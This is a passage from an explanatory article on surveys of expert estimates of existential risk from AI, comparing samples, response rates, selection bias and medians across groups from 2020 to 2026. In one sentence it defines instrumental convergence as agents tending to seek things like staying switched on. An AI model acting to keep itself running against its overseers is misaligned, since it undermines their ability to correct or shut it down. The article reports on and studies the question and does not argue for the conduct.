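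Clarke and colleagues tried to limit secondhand opinions by asking for people who had formed their own views. One of their respondents, who later commented on *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, thought that risk poll had picked up secondhand opinions. The commenter and some former colleagues had received the scenario survey but not the poll. The commenter guessed that the poll's broader audience included more people with less expertise, who tend to adopt whatever they take to be the expert consensus. If experts state low numbers in public to avoid sounding alarmist, people who defer to them will give low numbers too, even in private.

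Another reader of the results was surprised by how widely the answers varied, and suggested that future surveys ask for two estimates. The first would reflect only the respondent's own reasoning, and the second would also take into account what other informed people think. The reader predicted that the second estimates would vary less. For example, a researcher whose own reasoning leads to 60 per cent, but who respects several colleagues who say 5, might reasonably report 20. If many respondents do this, the survey counts those colleagues' opinions several times. Without both estimates, nobody can tell how many answers were adjusted.

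### What other groups answered

Surveys of other groups give some idea of how much the results depend on who answers. The table lists the newest first. The questions define catastrophe differently and set different deadlines, which can change the answers considerably, so only large differences mean much.

| Group | Year | Replies | Response rate | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
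| Attendees of a summit on existential risk | 2026 | 59 | – | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5–10% |
| Machine learning researchers | 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same | 5–10% |
| Existential risk experts | 2022 | 15 | – | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
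| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | – | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Risk poll | 2021 | 43 | 38% | Drastic loss of the future's value from misaligned AI | 30% |
| Scenario survey | 2020 | 75 | 56% | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |

The newest figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk and AI safety work. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The mean was 34 per cent and the median 25 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with half between 14 and 50 per cent and nine at 70 per cent or more. The question did not mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of events such as nuclear war, so the mean and median are not estimates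 of the risk from AI alone.

Readers criticised the summit's sample for much the same reasons that apply to the 2020 and 2021 surveys. One complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent people who held them, and then presented their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. This reader guessed that the attendees represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that the event was bound to attract people concerned about existential risk, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Another reader pointed out that people who think advanced AI is far away seldom become safety leaders, and that those worried about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would not go to such an event.

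Severin Field surveyed a wider group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), emailing about 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field received 111 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5 (strong agreement) rather than giving probabilities. Safety researchers averaged 1.6 for the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

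The contrast is striking but depends on very few people. Only 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, and their average for each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Most of the safety researchers had also come through the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Field acknowledged that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and hoped that reporting each profession separately would reduce the problem. This helps only in part, because worried academics may also be more likely to reply than other academics.

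Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on) were less likely to say that the risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers, and some people may know the literature because they were already worried. Reading a short text about AI also barely changed respondents' opinions.

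The AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers are much larger, but most of the people they contacted did not reply. In 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published at one of six leading venues the year before. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9 per cent. By Manski's method, the mean for everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 1 to 86 per cent. This range is wider than the risk poll's, although the survey had more than 60 times as many respondents.

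Grace and colleagues did far more than the organisers of the two smaller surveys to make a large bias unlikely. Their invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and they paid respondents $50 after a trial in which payment substantially raised the response rate. Katja Grace reported in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that they had also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to take part but gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation would have made the extinction estimates too low.

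Grace thought safety researchers were probably more likely than others to reply, but too few to affect the results much. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that the 5 per cent figure did not come from people already very worried about AI, but weaker evidence about people who declined to take part.

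Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to answer, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end humanity, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. If many others declined for the same reasons, the survey would have lost some of the strongest sceptics.

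A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that something like 10 per cent of non-respondents could have stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace thought the share was unlikely to be that high. Suppose it was 10 per cent, all of these people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The median for everyone contacted would then be the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5 per cent, because 42 per cent of respondents answered below that. Objections like Dietterich's would have to be considerably more common to change the median.

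Surveys from before 2020 found a similar gap between specialists in the future of AI and other researchers. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014, and those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, compared with around 7 per cent among those in ordinary technical research. He warned that the least speculative people might not have returned the survey because they thought the whole subject was stupid.

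The lowest estimates came from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results Grace and colleagues summarise. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It was 3 per cent among AI experts and 4.75 per cent among 15 experts on existential risk in general. Superforecasters had not chosen their work because they feared AI, so the selection effect in the safety field does not apply to them. But their record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a few years, and it is unclear how well their accuracy carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

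The existential risk experts were probably the group most like the respondents to the scenario survey, whose median for the next 50 years was 5 per cent. The experts' median was almost identical, but the tournament counted only extinction. The experts' figure also came from just 15 people, so its likely range was wide, from about 2 to 14 per cent.
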